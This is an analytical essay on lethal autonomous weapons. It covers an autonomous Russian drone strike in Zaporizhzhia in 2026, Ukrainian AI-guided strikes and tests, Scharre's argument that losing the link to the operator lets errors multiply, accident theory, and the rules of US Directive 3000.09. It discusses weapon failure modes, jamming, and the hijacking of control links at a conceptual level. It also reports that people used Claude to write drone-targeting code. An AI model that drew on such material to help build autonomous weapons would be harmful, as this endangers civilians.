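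It is also hard to say what would have counted as an error. If the target profile was everything the software could recognize in a given area, it would have included wounded soldiers and villagers fetching belongings as well as armed soldiers, and the choice of area would have been the only real safeguard. Kokhanovskyy's description doesn't show that the software could tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones.

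Kokhanovskyy said the unit planned from the start to let the drones search alone, but Svitan describes the mode differently. He told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that switches on when a drone loses contact much too far away to fly home. If Svitan is right, enemy jamming can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon at a time and place its operator did not choose. The commander would have to consider before every ordinary flight what the software might find if the link failed.

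Kokhanovskyy called the mission a test and said the army had not adopted the method widely, because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. The ban alone would explain why nobody repeated the test. One academic, according to Tom's Hardware, concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved works better, but that doesn't follow.

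### The strike of 6 July 2026

The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is 14 kilometres from the front line. Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards it, and none of them transmitted radio signals. One missed the station, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

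The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), explains how Ukrainian officers and drone experts think the weapon worked. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approached, its software searched the camera image for objects it had been trained to recognize, in this case probably propane tanks, and chose one to hit.

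The evidence came from the wreckage of Molniyas, cheap Russian drones that had video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that start at $249 and are sold for robotics and student projects. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own. The company doesn't sell the module in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

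The module was unencrypted, so the specialists could read its contents. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of objects the drone would recognize and attack.

The table separates the parts of this account by how well the public evidence supports them.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone hit the building and killed three people | Victims' identities, damage at the site | Established |
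| The drones flew without a link | No antennas on the wreckage, no signals from the group | Strong |
| The software on the recovered module could select propane tanks | Ukrainian specialists' reading of the code | Fairly strong, but from one side in the war |
| The fatal drone carried the same software | Similar drones in the same series of attacks | Inferred |
| The fatal drone was heading for the propane tanks | Its course and the software's training | Inferred |
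| It hit the wall because it failed to avoid the building | The point of impact | Inferred |

The missing antennas first made Ukrainian commanders suspicious, but they don't prove that software chose the target. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone without antennas could simply follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as many older long-range weapons do. The camera and computer don't prove it either, because a drone may need both just to navigate. The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that only flew to a point on a map wouldn't need a list of objects to attack.

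It isn't clear which drone the module came from. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials spoke of the module "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but they showed reporters the remains of two other drones, which had not exploded. The wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in the article. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, says the modules came from other drones. Russia was sending these drones in waves and had been testing autonomous ones in the area since May, according to Ukraine, so the fatal drone probably had similar software. But engineers may change the software between waves during testing.

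Unexploded drones malfunctioned in some way, so they also may not represent those that reached a target. Even a perfectly preserved program shows only what the drone could attack. To learn what it had selected in its last seconds, investigators would need a log of its detections or a saved image, and none of the public accounts mentions either.

Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said this would hold only if the findings were confirmed. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but these may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody could trace to the software's target selection. Earlier drones may also have killed civilians this way without leaving a readable computer behind.

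### Where the error was

If the investigators are right about the programmed route, the Russian operators deliberately chose a civilian petrol station. Local officials told reporters that drones had also targeted fuel pumps and propane tanks elsewhere in the area. If the software then selected a propane tank, it correctly matched the object to its target profile. With a more accurate detector, the drone would have hit the tank more reliably, which could have caused a larger explosion.

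The fault was probably in the drone's flight. According to most accounts, it "failed to manoeuvre around" the building, and according to Glavcom's report, it caught the wall while turning. Tracking software steers towards a point in the camera image, even if a building is in the way, unless it also looks for obstacles. Detecting obstacles is harder with a single camera because it doesn't measure distance directly.

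A fixed-wing drone can't hover while its software works out a new path. At 25 metres per second, banked at 45 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 64 metres. To move 10 metres to one side, it has to start turning about 35 metres before a wall, or 1.4 seconds before impact, and it needs extra time to roll into the turn. These figures are illustrative and not measurements of the Molniya, but they show how little time a small, fast drone has to avoid a building in a built-up area.

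Wind or damage could also have pushed the drone off course, or the software could have mistaken something on the building for a tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, thinks the developers trained the system in a virtual environment. If he is right, real streets would differ from its training images (a problem called distribution shift), making a misclassification more plausible. Nobody can rule out a misclassification without the fatal drone's own data.

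So the deaths probably resulted from an accident during an intentional attack on a civilian site. The operators had not sent the drone to hit the apartment building, which makes this an unintended engagement. But describing the deaths simply as a computer's mistake would be misleading, because anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can expect to endanger people nearby.

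Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He is right that they probably never knew these people were there, but they chose the station as well as the category. We hold a gunner who shells a petrol station responsible for choosing to fire at it, even though the gunner doesn't select a victim either.

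The same detail makes the drone harder to classify. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", and the tanks at one station could arguably be such a group. But if the software would also have attacked a similar tank three streets away, the drone was autonomous under the directive. This depends on whether the program limited the search to the station. The published findings list types of target but no such limit. By the Red Cross definition, the weapon was autonomous either way, because its sensors and software determined the object, time and exact place of the strike.

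### What a link could have changed

With working video and controls, an operator might have seen the building in time to steer around it, or noticed the people beside it and called off the attack. But the operator would have had only a second or two to react to the wall. The drone was also flying low among buildings, which can block a signal, and a jammer near the station would have been most effective there. Last-mile guidance would have taken over at about the same point, so the drone might still have hit the wall even if a person had chosen the tank.

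A radio link would also not have prevented the station from being chosen as a target. An operator who wants to hit it has no reason to call off a drone that is on course. Russian drones with human pilots have caused heavy civilian losses in Ukraine, so a person watching the screen protects bystanders only if willing to spare them.

The missing radio link removed a protection that did not depend on the operator's intentions. The city's defenders could have jammed a radio-controlled drone or detected its transmissions, which might have given people more warning. To stop a drone that doesn't use radio, they need to see or hear it and then shoot it down.

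According to Rzeczpospolita, Ukrainians have stretched nets over hundreds of kilometres of road and placed plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that recognition software won't identify the tanks. The sheets may well work, since even ordinary camouflage can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy. The public accounts don't describe what the drone's software does when it finds no tank. The sheets protect the station if the drone crashes or flies on, but if it accepts the next best match, they may divert it into something else nearby.

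Supporters of military AI argue that an autonomous drone can reassess the scene until just before impact, whereas nobody can redirect an artillery shell after firing it. The comparison is fair for an army that would otherwise use shells, but reassessment helps only if the drone's software is programmed to detect reasons not to attack. A program that searches only for propane tanks will not react to a student running past one.

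### Evidence that only wreckage can provide

After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, investigators could question the crews, and the Tornado's data recorder survived. When a drone attacks without a radio link, no operator watches the attack, and there is no video at a control station and no record of commands. Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The lack of evidence also makes ordinary mistakes harder to correct, because the army that launched the drone may not find out about them. At Bakhmut, even the unit responsible had to send other drones to see what it had hit.

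A drone that chooses its own target can look identical to one that leaves the choice to a person. According to Hindustan Times, the two may share an airframe, a camera and a computer, and differ only in software and in whether a person made the final decision. The specialists in Ukraine could tell them apart because the drones had failed to explode and the developers had left the module unencrypted. Encryption is easy to add, and the publicity gives Russia a reason to start using it. A manufacturer could build in a protected recorder that survives the explosion, but an army at war will worry that the enemy would recover it first.

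### AI-guided strikes and tests in September 2026

Ukraine reportedly uses mostly last-mile AI guidance. Euromaidan Press (2026), citing the defence ministry, reports that the AI on Ukraine's longer-range drones is inactive for part of the flight and takes over as the drone approaches its target. The ministry says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year and that a human still makes the decision to strike.

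The ministry gives no starting figure, so the increase could be from 10 strikes to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. It doesn't give the number of attempts either. If the army used ten times as many guided drones and their hit rate stayed the same, successes would rise tenfold without any improvement in the software. The count also leaves out strikes on the wrong object, so it doesn't show how often the guidance makes dangerous errors.

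The ministry also tested guidance modules from seven companies under the same conditions. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle in two out of three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

This is better evidence than a company's own claims, but three attempts are very few. If a module hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A module that hits 75% of the time will therefore pass 84% of trials, and one that hits 50% of the time will pass 50%. The result suggests that most of the modules can usually follow a vehicle, but it doesn't show how reliable any one of them is.

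The published conditions don't mention other vehicles on the course, so a module could pass without being able to tell a military vehicle from a farm truck, and they don't mention smoke or jamming. At 20 metres per second, a drone needs 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, or longer if the target is driving away. The test would be more useful if a second vehicle crossed the target's path during that time and the testers counted how often the drone switched to it.

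A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can stay in the air while it looks for a target, and its range exceeds 200 kilometres. Janes describes its optical system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. This capability doesn't contradict the ministry's statement that people decide, but outsiders can't check which targets a person had chosen before the software took over.

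Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tried them against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. Nobody has published evidence from these tests comparable to the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, so his statement is as hard to verify as Kokhanovskyy's.

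### Later findings about Russian development

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned a small team of Russian freelance developers who were using Claude, its AI model, to write software for a drone swarm. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026) says the software could select targets, including people, and issue the command to detonate without a human decision. The developers trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage and simulated missions at real locations in Ukraine. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes the intended weapon as a fully autonomous swarm of small kamikaze drones.

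Anthropic could see the developers' code in unusual detail. The team had run the software on real circuit boards, but it is unclear whether it ever flew on a drone. Anthropic also judged that the team was not part of the Russian state. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Russia has fielded, but it does suggest that a few freelancers can now attempt similar work. A target category for people is more dangerous than one for propane tanks because a camera often can't show whether a person is a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender.

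Molfar's study, published in November, describes Russian research on larger weapons, including jet-powered drones and cruise missiles that would search for targets themselves. Some of its evidence comes from patents for recognizing military vehicles and guiding aircraft, which don't show that a working weapon exists. The hardware evidence is somewhat stronger. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin module, dated by its markings to March 2025, in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile. The missile may use the module only for navigation, and specialists would again need to read the software to find out.

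## Why distance from the operator raises the cost of an error

The Russian drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no radio link, so after one hit an apartment building, the operators could not call back any that were still in the air. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argued that being unable to recall a weapon makes autonomous weapons more dangerous than similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. All weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, but Scharre was concerned with how much damage an autonomous weapon can do before a person corrects it.

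### Scharre's argument

Scharre assumes that the weapon usually attacks the right targets and does so lawfully, so his argument doesn't depend on autonomous weapons making more mistakes than soldiers. An operator can keep control of such a weapon by predicting where it will fail and not using it there, or by correcting it when it fails. Failures become harder to predict as the software becomes more complex, so operators have to rely more on correction.

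He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do after it fails and before someone corrects it. This depends on the warhead's power, the kind of target, the amount of ammunition, how fast the weapon attacks, how far it can travel and how long correction takes.

To show this, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, assuming they all use the same seeker and make the same mistake. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it encounters few wrong targets. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours before diving at a radar, so it is more likely to encounter a wrong target, though it can hit only one.

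The other two weapons are hypothetical reusable drones. If an operator had to approve each target, a fault would do about as little damage as one in the HARM. Without that approval, the drone could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles.

Launching a Harpy is a decision to attack, but an army could send a reusable drone to patrol a tense border before any fighting began. If the drone then attacked a real enemy radar, it could start a war that its commanders were trying to avoid.

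A faulty weapon can cause trouble even if it never fires. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, with the point that troops would have to avoid an area where an armed craft was ignoring commands, much as they would a minefield.

### Noticing, deciding and stopping

The time to correction runs from the weapon's first wrong act until a person can stop the next one. In that time, someone has to notice the error, decide what to do about it and stop the weapon.

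A distant operator is slower to notice an error because they have to rely on the weapon's own sensors to reveal it. They also take longer to decide what to do because they can't look around or ask someone at the scene. The signal's travel time adds little delay by comparison. If video from a drone travels through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up and the operator's command returns the same way, the two trips take about half a second. A distant operator can also stop the weapon only through its software, whereas a person beside it could cut its power if it stopped responding to commands.

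If the link fails, the operator may not notice an error until the weapon returns or someone inspects the target, and a single-use drone does not return. Scharre compares this to leaving a thermostat running in an empty house and finding out how it behaved only when you get home. Even if the operator learns of the error another way, a stop command can't reach the weapons still in the air. Other weapons have no mechanism for a stop command to activate. The Taiwanese crew that launched a missile by mistake in 2016 soon knew about it, but the missile had no self-destruct device.

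A faster weapon can make more attacks in the time a person needs to react. Speed can also slow the person's decision, because an operator who sees four explosions in ten seconds has to work out which were wrong. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, warns that people who approve or supervise attacks may become liabilities as combat speeds up, and gives the Phalanx gun as an example. Similarly, Scharre notes that a person working with a computer can beat a computer alone in a slow chess game but adds nothing when each side has only 30 to 60 seconds.

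### A simple model of wrong attacks

Let *N* be the number of weapons, *a* the number of attacks each makes per hour, *w* the share of attacks that are wrong and *T* the number of hours until the error is corrected. The expected number of wrong attacks is *N* × *a* × *w* × *T*. If each weapon has ammunition for only *m* attacks, the expected number can't exceed *N* × *m* × *w*.

Suppose an army has 50 single-use drones and a shared fault makes 60% of their attacks wrong. If it launches them all together with no link to an operator, about 30 attacks will be wrong. If the drones attack one at a time and an operator stops the rest after seeing the first five results, about 3 will be wrong. The table gives variations of this invented example.

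| Weapons | Attacks before correction | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 single-use drones, launched together, no link | 50 | 30 |
| 50 single-use drones, stopped after five results | 5 | 3 |
| 50 single-use drones with a link, 60 attacks an hour in total, stopped after 10 minutes | 10 | 6 |
| 50 reusable drones with four missiles each, no link | 200 | 120 |
| One single-use drone, no link | 1 | 0.6 |

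At 60 attacks an hour, the army would use up its 50 single-use drones in 50 minutes. A correction that took two hours would therefore be no worse than one that took 50 minutes, because no drones would be left to stop.

Five results would almost certainly reveal a fault this common, because the chance that at least one of the five attacks is wrong is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If only 5% of attacks were wrong, that chance would fall to 23%, and the operator would probably let the other 45 drones continue. But those drones would make only about two wrong attacks, so checking early results prevents the most harm when errors are frequent.

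Testers are also more likely to find frequent errors than rare ones before a weapon enters service, so the operator is needed mainly for faults that appear only in the field, such as the Patriot's clock error.

The model treats all wrong attacks as equally bad, although hitting a hospital is far worse than hitting an empty truck. It also assumes that the operator can recognize a wrong attack, but a burning tractor may look much like a burning tank on a small screen.

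### The same fault in every weapon

Copies of a program contain the same errors, so weapons that share software are prone to common-mode failure. Scharre's example is the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, when the computers of eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. The developers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

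Shared faults make average failure rates misleading. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The average is ten failures a day, whether or not the drones share a fault. If the failures are independent, about ten drones fail each day, and 50 failures in one day almost never happen. If every failure comes from one shared fault, no drones fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day.

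Quick correction is much more valuable when a failure comes from a fault the drones share, because grounding the rest may then prevent nearly all the harm. If the army grounds all its drones after one independent failure, it mostly grounds drones that work properly.

Scharre argues that soldiers are safer in this respect because they vary more than copies of a program do, but he may overestimate the difference. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system, and soldiers who use the same faulty map can all fire at the wrong village. An army could also make its weapons less alike by buying software from several companies, though this would help less if the companies had trained it on the same pictures.

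### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Scharre doubts that testing can remove all such faults. He cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's roughly 20 million lines of code would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Accidents can also happen when parts that work correctly interact in unexpected ways.

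This second idea comes from normal accident theory, which Ding rejected as an explanation of the Dhahran failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory in the 1980s. He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that the people running it can't see or foresee, and tightly coupled if there is so little slack between its parts that a failure in one quickly spreads to the next. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

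The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Scharre describes it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. Another valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. This all happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one, even though they were in the plant's own control room.

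An autonomous weapon is tightly coupled because it goes straight from identifying a target to attacking it. If a person has to approve each attack, the pause gives people a chance to notice that the last one went wrong. Scharre compares this pause to a stock-market circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices fall too fast. US regulators pursued such rules after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 10% in the Dow Jones index within minutes. No regulator can halt a battle, so armed forces have to build such pauses into their own weapons.

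Perrow's theory is hard to test. Any system with some chance of failure will fail if it runs long enough, so even 40 years without an accident wouldn't disprove the theory. A commander deciding whether to use a weapon needs to know how often it will fail, and Scharre concedes that nobody can reliably predict the rate of such accidents.

The main reply comes from research on high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the field began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on studies of air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and a Californian power company. All three had the complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow, but they were far more reliable than theories of organization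 predicted.

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then started SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified. Serious accidents in complex systems can therefore be very rare, but Scharre thinks it would be practically impossible to apply the same standards to every autonomous weapon in many different armed forces.

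High-reliability theory holds that organizations stay safe partly because people on the spot can respond quickly to surprises. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that an autonomous weapon may operate almost entirely out of its operators' sight, so they may get no chance to respond, however good their habits are. The research on reliable organizations therefore supports Scharre's claim that distance is dangerous, even though it weakens Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable.

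The two theories also differ on backups, such as a skydiver's reserve parachute. High-reliability researchers recommend them, but UNIDIR warns that they can cause accidents by making a system more complicated and encouraging people to take risks. A commander who trusts a remote stop button might launch more weapons than he would without one.

Some engineers think both theories are inadequate. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the findings about reliable organizations have limited use in complex, high-risk systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also criticize treating reliability and safety as the same thing. The difference is important for weapons because a drone that reliably hits a petrol station's propane tanks is still very dangerous to anyone nearby.

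### Local knowledge, surrender and evidence

Distance can also leave an operator without knowledge of the place under attack. Ramos (2026) points out in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers try to tell which from the child's behaviour and surroundings. A soldier who has patrolled the same road for weeks may also know that children play there every afternoon.

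A good link can provide some of this knowledge. On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E attacked what headquarters believed was a radar in Serbia. An officer in the aircraft steered the weapon remotely, using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer turned the weapon into an empty field. The recording later clearly showed a church, and no one could positively identify a radar in the footage. If the weapon had followed its coordinates without a link, it might well have hit the church.

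The law of armed conflict forbids attacking anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. An operator watching a video can see a man raise his hands and call off the attack. To do the same, software would have to recognize raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped rifle and a wounded man who can't lift his arms. The law also requires a warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit one.

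A drone could carry a loudspeaker to give warnings, but someone or something would have to judge whether people were leaving. An artillery shell can't give a warning or accept a surrender either, so this objection is strongest when an autonomous weapon replaces soldiers on the ground or a drone whose operator is watching.

Autonomy's effect on the evidence left after an attack is less clear. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* recommends discussing the risk that AI will make targeting decisions harder to examine. NSCAI, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, suggests that well-designed systems could instead allow detailed audits of decisions by operators and their commanders. Both could be right, depending on the weapon. One that returns, or transmits its records before impact, may leave better evidence than a soldier's memory, but a single-use drone without a link may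 leave none.

Without evidence of what the weapons hit, the same fault can continue from one launch to the next. Suppose nobody learns what the 50 drones in the earlier example hit, and the army launches another 50 on each of the next four days. The expected number of wrong attacks rises from 30 to 150 over the five days.

### When a remote weapon may be safer

An uncrewed weapon can hold fire where a crew would shoot to save their own lives, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado. NSCAI argues more generally that autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks and civilian deaths if armed forces design, test and use them properly.

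In the model, holding fire lowers the share of attacks that are wrong, which can make up for a slow correction. If the 50 drones without a link had an error rate of 6% instead of 60%, they would make about 3 wrong attacks, as few as the drones with an operator. Low error rates are easiest to achieve where little can confuse the software. Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. This objection therefore limits Scharre's argument and could defeat it where there are very few civilians or friendly forces.

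But an uncrewed weapon holds fire only if its designers program it to. Scharre describes a "fail-dangerous" setting, in which a craft that loses its link attacks only targets that a person has already approved but may still shoot in self-defence. He thinks this might be justified. But it would give up some of the advantage of having no crew, because the craft could kill people to save itself. An automatic gun that protects a ship or a city often can't wait, since people may die if it does.

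A single small warhead also limits the harm. Scharre acknowledges this for the Harpy, which can hit at most one wrong target. If an army launches such drones one at a time and inspects each result before sending the next, it can correct a fault after one wrong attack, even without a link. His argument about repeated errors fails in that case, but it holds when the army launches many drones together or launches the next before it knows what the last one hit. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or over 100 a day, which would leave little time to inspect each result.

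Even a small warhead may kill many people if it hits a fuel tank in a crowded street, and it may lead to a wider conflict if it hits a foreign warship during a crisis.

### Mistakes by people on the spot

People close to the fighting also make mistakes. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported seeing movement. He authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still believes a person should make such decisions, but he thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped.

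Sometimes an operator's distance from the weapon makes no difference. At Lohatla, the soldiers beside the gun had no more chance to stop the burst than someone in another country would have had. Scharre's argument about time to correction fails in such cases, unless the weapon is about to fire again.

In slower failures, mistakes by nearby operators are weaker evidence against Scharre, because he claims that people can prevent an error from happening again and again, not that they always prevent the first one. Ramos, for example, learned of his mistake from a panicked radio call.

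Scharre also thinks that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft in 2003, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss were likely to recur. This is plausible, but the record only partly supports it, since the crews at the batteries did not prevent the second shootdown.

Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise automated weapons, which is a more serious problem for Scharre. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that time pressure and excessive trust in machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. If so, corrections will take much longer than a weapon's designers expect, even with a working link. Distance would still make errors worse, but the gap between a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one would be smaller than in the table.

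### Links that an enemy can jam or take over

A link that lets an operator stop a weapon may also let an enemy take control of it. In 2015 two hackers revealed that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* explains that someone who hijacks a remotely piloted aircraft has to replicate its controls to fly it. Hijacking an autonomous weapon could be easier, because the attacker would need to change only its general instructions and the weapon would carry them out on its own. If many weapons accepted the same false instructions, the result would be another common-mode failure.

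An army could leave out the link to protect its weapons from hackers. Scharre considers this a strange choice, because malicious software could still enter during maintenance, for instance from a USB drive, and nobody could then recall the weapon. He is probably right in most cases, though it depends on what the link can do. If an enemy took over a link that could only cancel attacks, he could protect his own forces but couldn't turn the weapons on anyone else. A link that could also assign targets would be more dangerous.

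Jamming is harder to avoid, and its effect depends on what the weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets a person has already approved, and "fail-deadly" if it may attack new targets it finds. An enemy who jams a fail-deadly weapon therefore controls how long an error lasts.

Scharre suggests moving the operator closer. Uncrewed craft would go ahead, and a person in a vehicle some way behind would approve their targets over a short-range link that resists jamming. The operator could correct errors sooner, but would again face some of the danger that uncrewed weapons are supposed to remove.

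Sometimes the operator has no usable link to the weapon at any distance. Radio works poorly under water, and UNIDIR notes that a commander may choose radio silence to surprise an enemy, even if it means nobody can shut down a weapon that goes wrong. These difficulties rule out remote correction, but they don't defeat Scharre's argument. Commanders then have to limit the harm before launch by sending fewer weapons with less ammunition into a smaller area.

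## Rules and tests meant to make wrongful attacks rare and limited

If nobody can correct a weapon in flight, its safety depends on how well people tested it and on where and how long they allowed it to search. The US Department of Defense sets rules for both in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires realistic tests, but even a long run of successful tests gives only limited evidence about rare errors. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive, while the Pentagon was trying to supply its forces with drones and counter-drone weapons much faster.

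### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government white paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. A person doesn't have to approve each target. It can be enough for them to decide when, where and how to use the weapon.

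Other rules deal with errors more directly. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which arises when parts of a system interact in ways the designers did not foresee.

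The controls must show operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. This rule addresses the kind of confusion Hawley described, which occurred near Karbala in 2003 when an order to make the launchers ready also allowed them to fire.

Testing has to continue after the first operational trials. If developers change the software, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in how the weapon is used, or in its surroundings, that call for more tests. In 1991 such a rule would have given officials a reason to retest the Patriot when crews began leaving batteries running for days.

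New autonomous weapons generally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they also check that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

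An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

The review dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision made it easier to follow. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to advise officials, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

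Outsiders can't judge how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon they had reviewed. The officials may have good reasons for secrecy, and Congress should learn more than the public does. The defence authorization act for 2025 requires a yearly report to the congressional defence committees on approved and deployed autonomous weapons through 2029, and the act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver.

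### Weapons that skip the senior review

Several kinds of weapon don't need senior approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including missiles like the Harpoon if the crew takes care that only selected targets are in the seeker's view. Autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage equipment ("materiel") rather than people.

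The Phalanx and the Patriot in automatic mode both appear to fit this exemption. They are also the autonomous weapons with the best-documented record of attacking friendly aircraft and ships. A weapon meant to engage only materiel can still kill people if its software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, which is how the crew of the Tornado died.

A good argument for the exemption is that these weapons protect people who could die within seconds, and that armed forces have used some of them for decades. The weapons still have to pass the directive's tests, and officials have to document why no senior review is necessary. But the exemption relies on supervision to prevent most errors, and the 2003 shootdowns give reason to doubt that it will.

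It also covers networked weapons located away from the base they defend, so the supervising operator may be some distance away. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The case for a fast automatic response is weaker there, because holding fire would mean losing a machine rather than a crew.

### Limits of time and area

Limits on search time and area reduce the number of objects a weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 400 metres wide. In an hour it searches 36 square kilometres. If there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a tank, the chance of at least one mistake is about 52%. A ten-minute search covers 6 square kilometres and reduces the chance to about 11%.

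The directive requires the weapon to stay within its commander's intentions, but it sets no maximum duration or area. A commander who intends a 24-hour search of a whole province satisfies that rule if the drone stays inside the province. Other rules, including the law of armed conflict, may still forbid the mission.

An area limit can fail if an enemy spoofs the weapon's satellite signal. A time limit is more robust because a simple timer needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam. Designers can also use a battery or fuel tank too small for the drone to go much beyond its mission, though wind may still carry it somewhere unexpected.

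When the limit expires, the weapon has to become harmless. It can disarm its warhead, which may leave explosives lying in a field, or destroy itself, which may drop fragments on people below. Either mechanism can fail. If one in 1,000 fails and an army launches 10,000 drones that find no target, about ten will remain dangerous. A second mechanism would reduce that number, but by much less if both depend on the same battery.

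### What a run of faultless tests can prove

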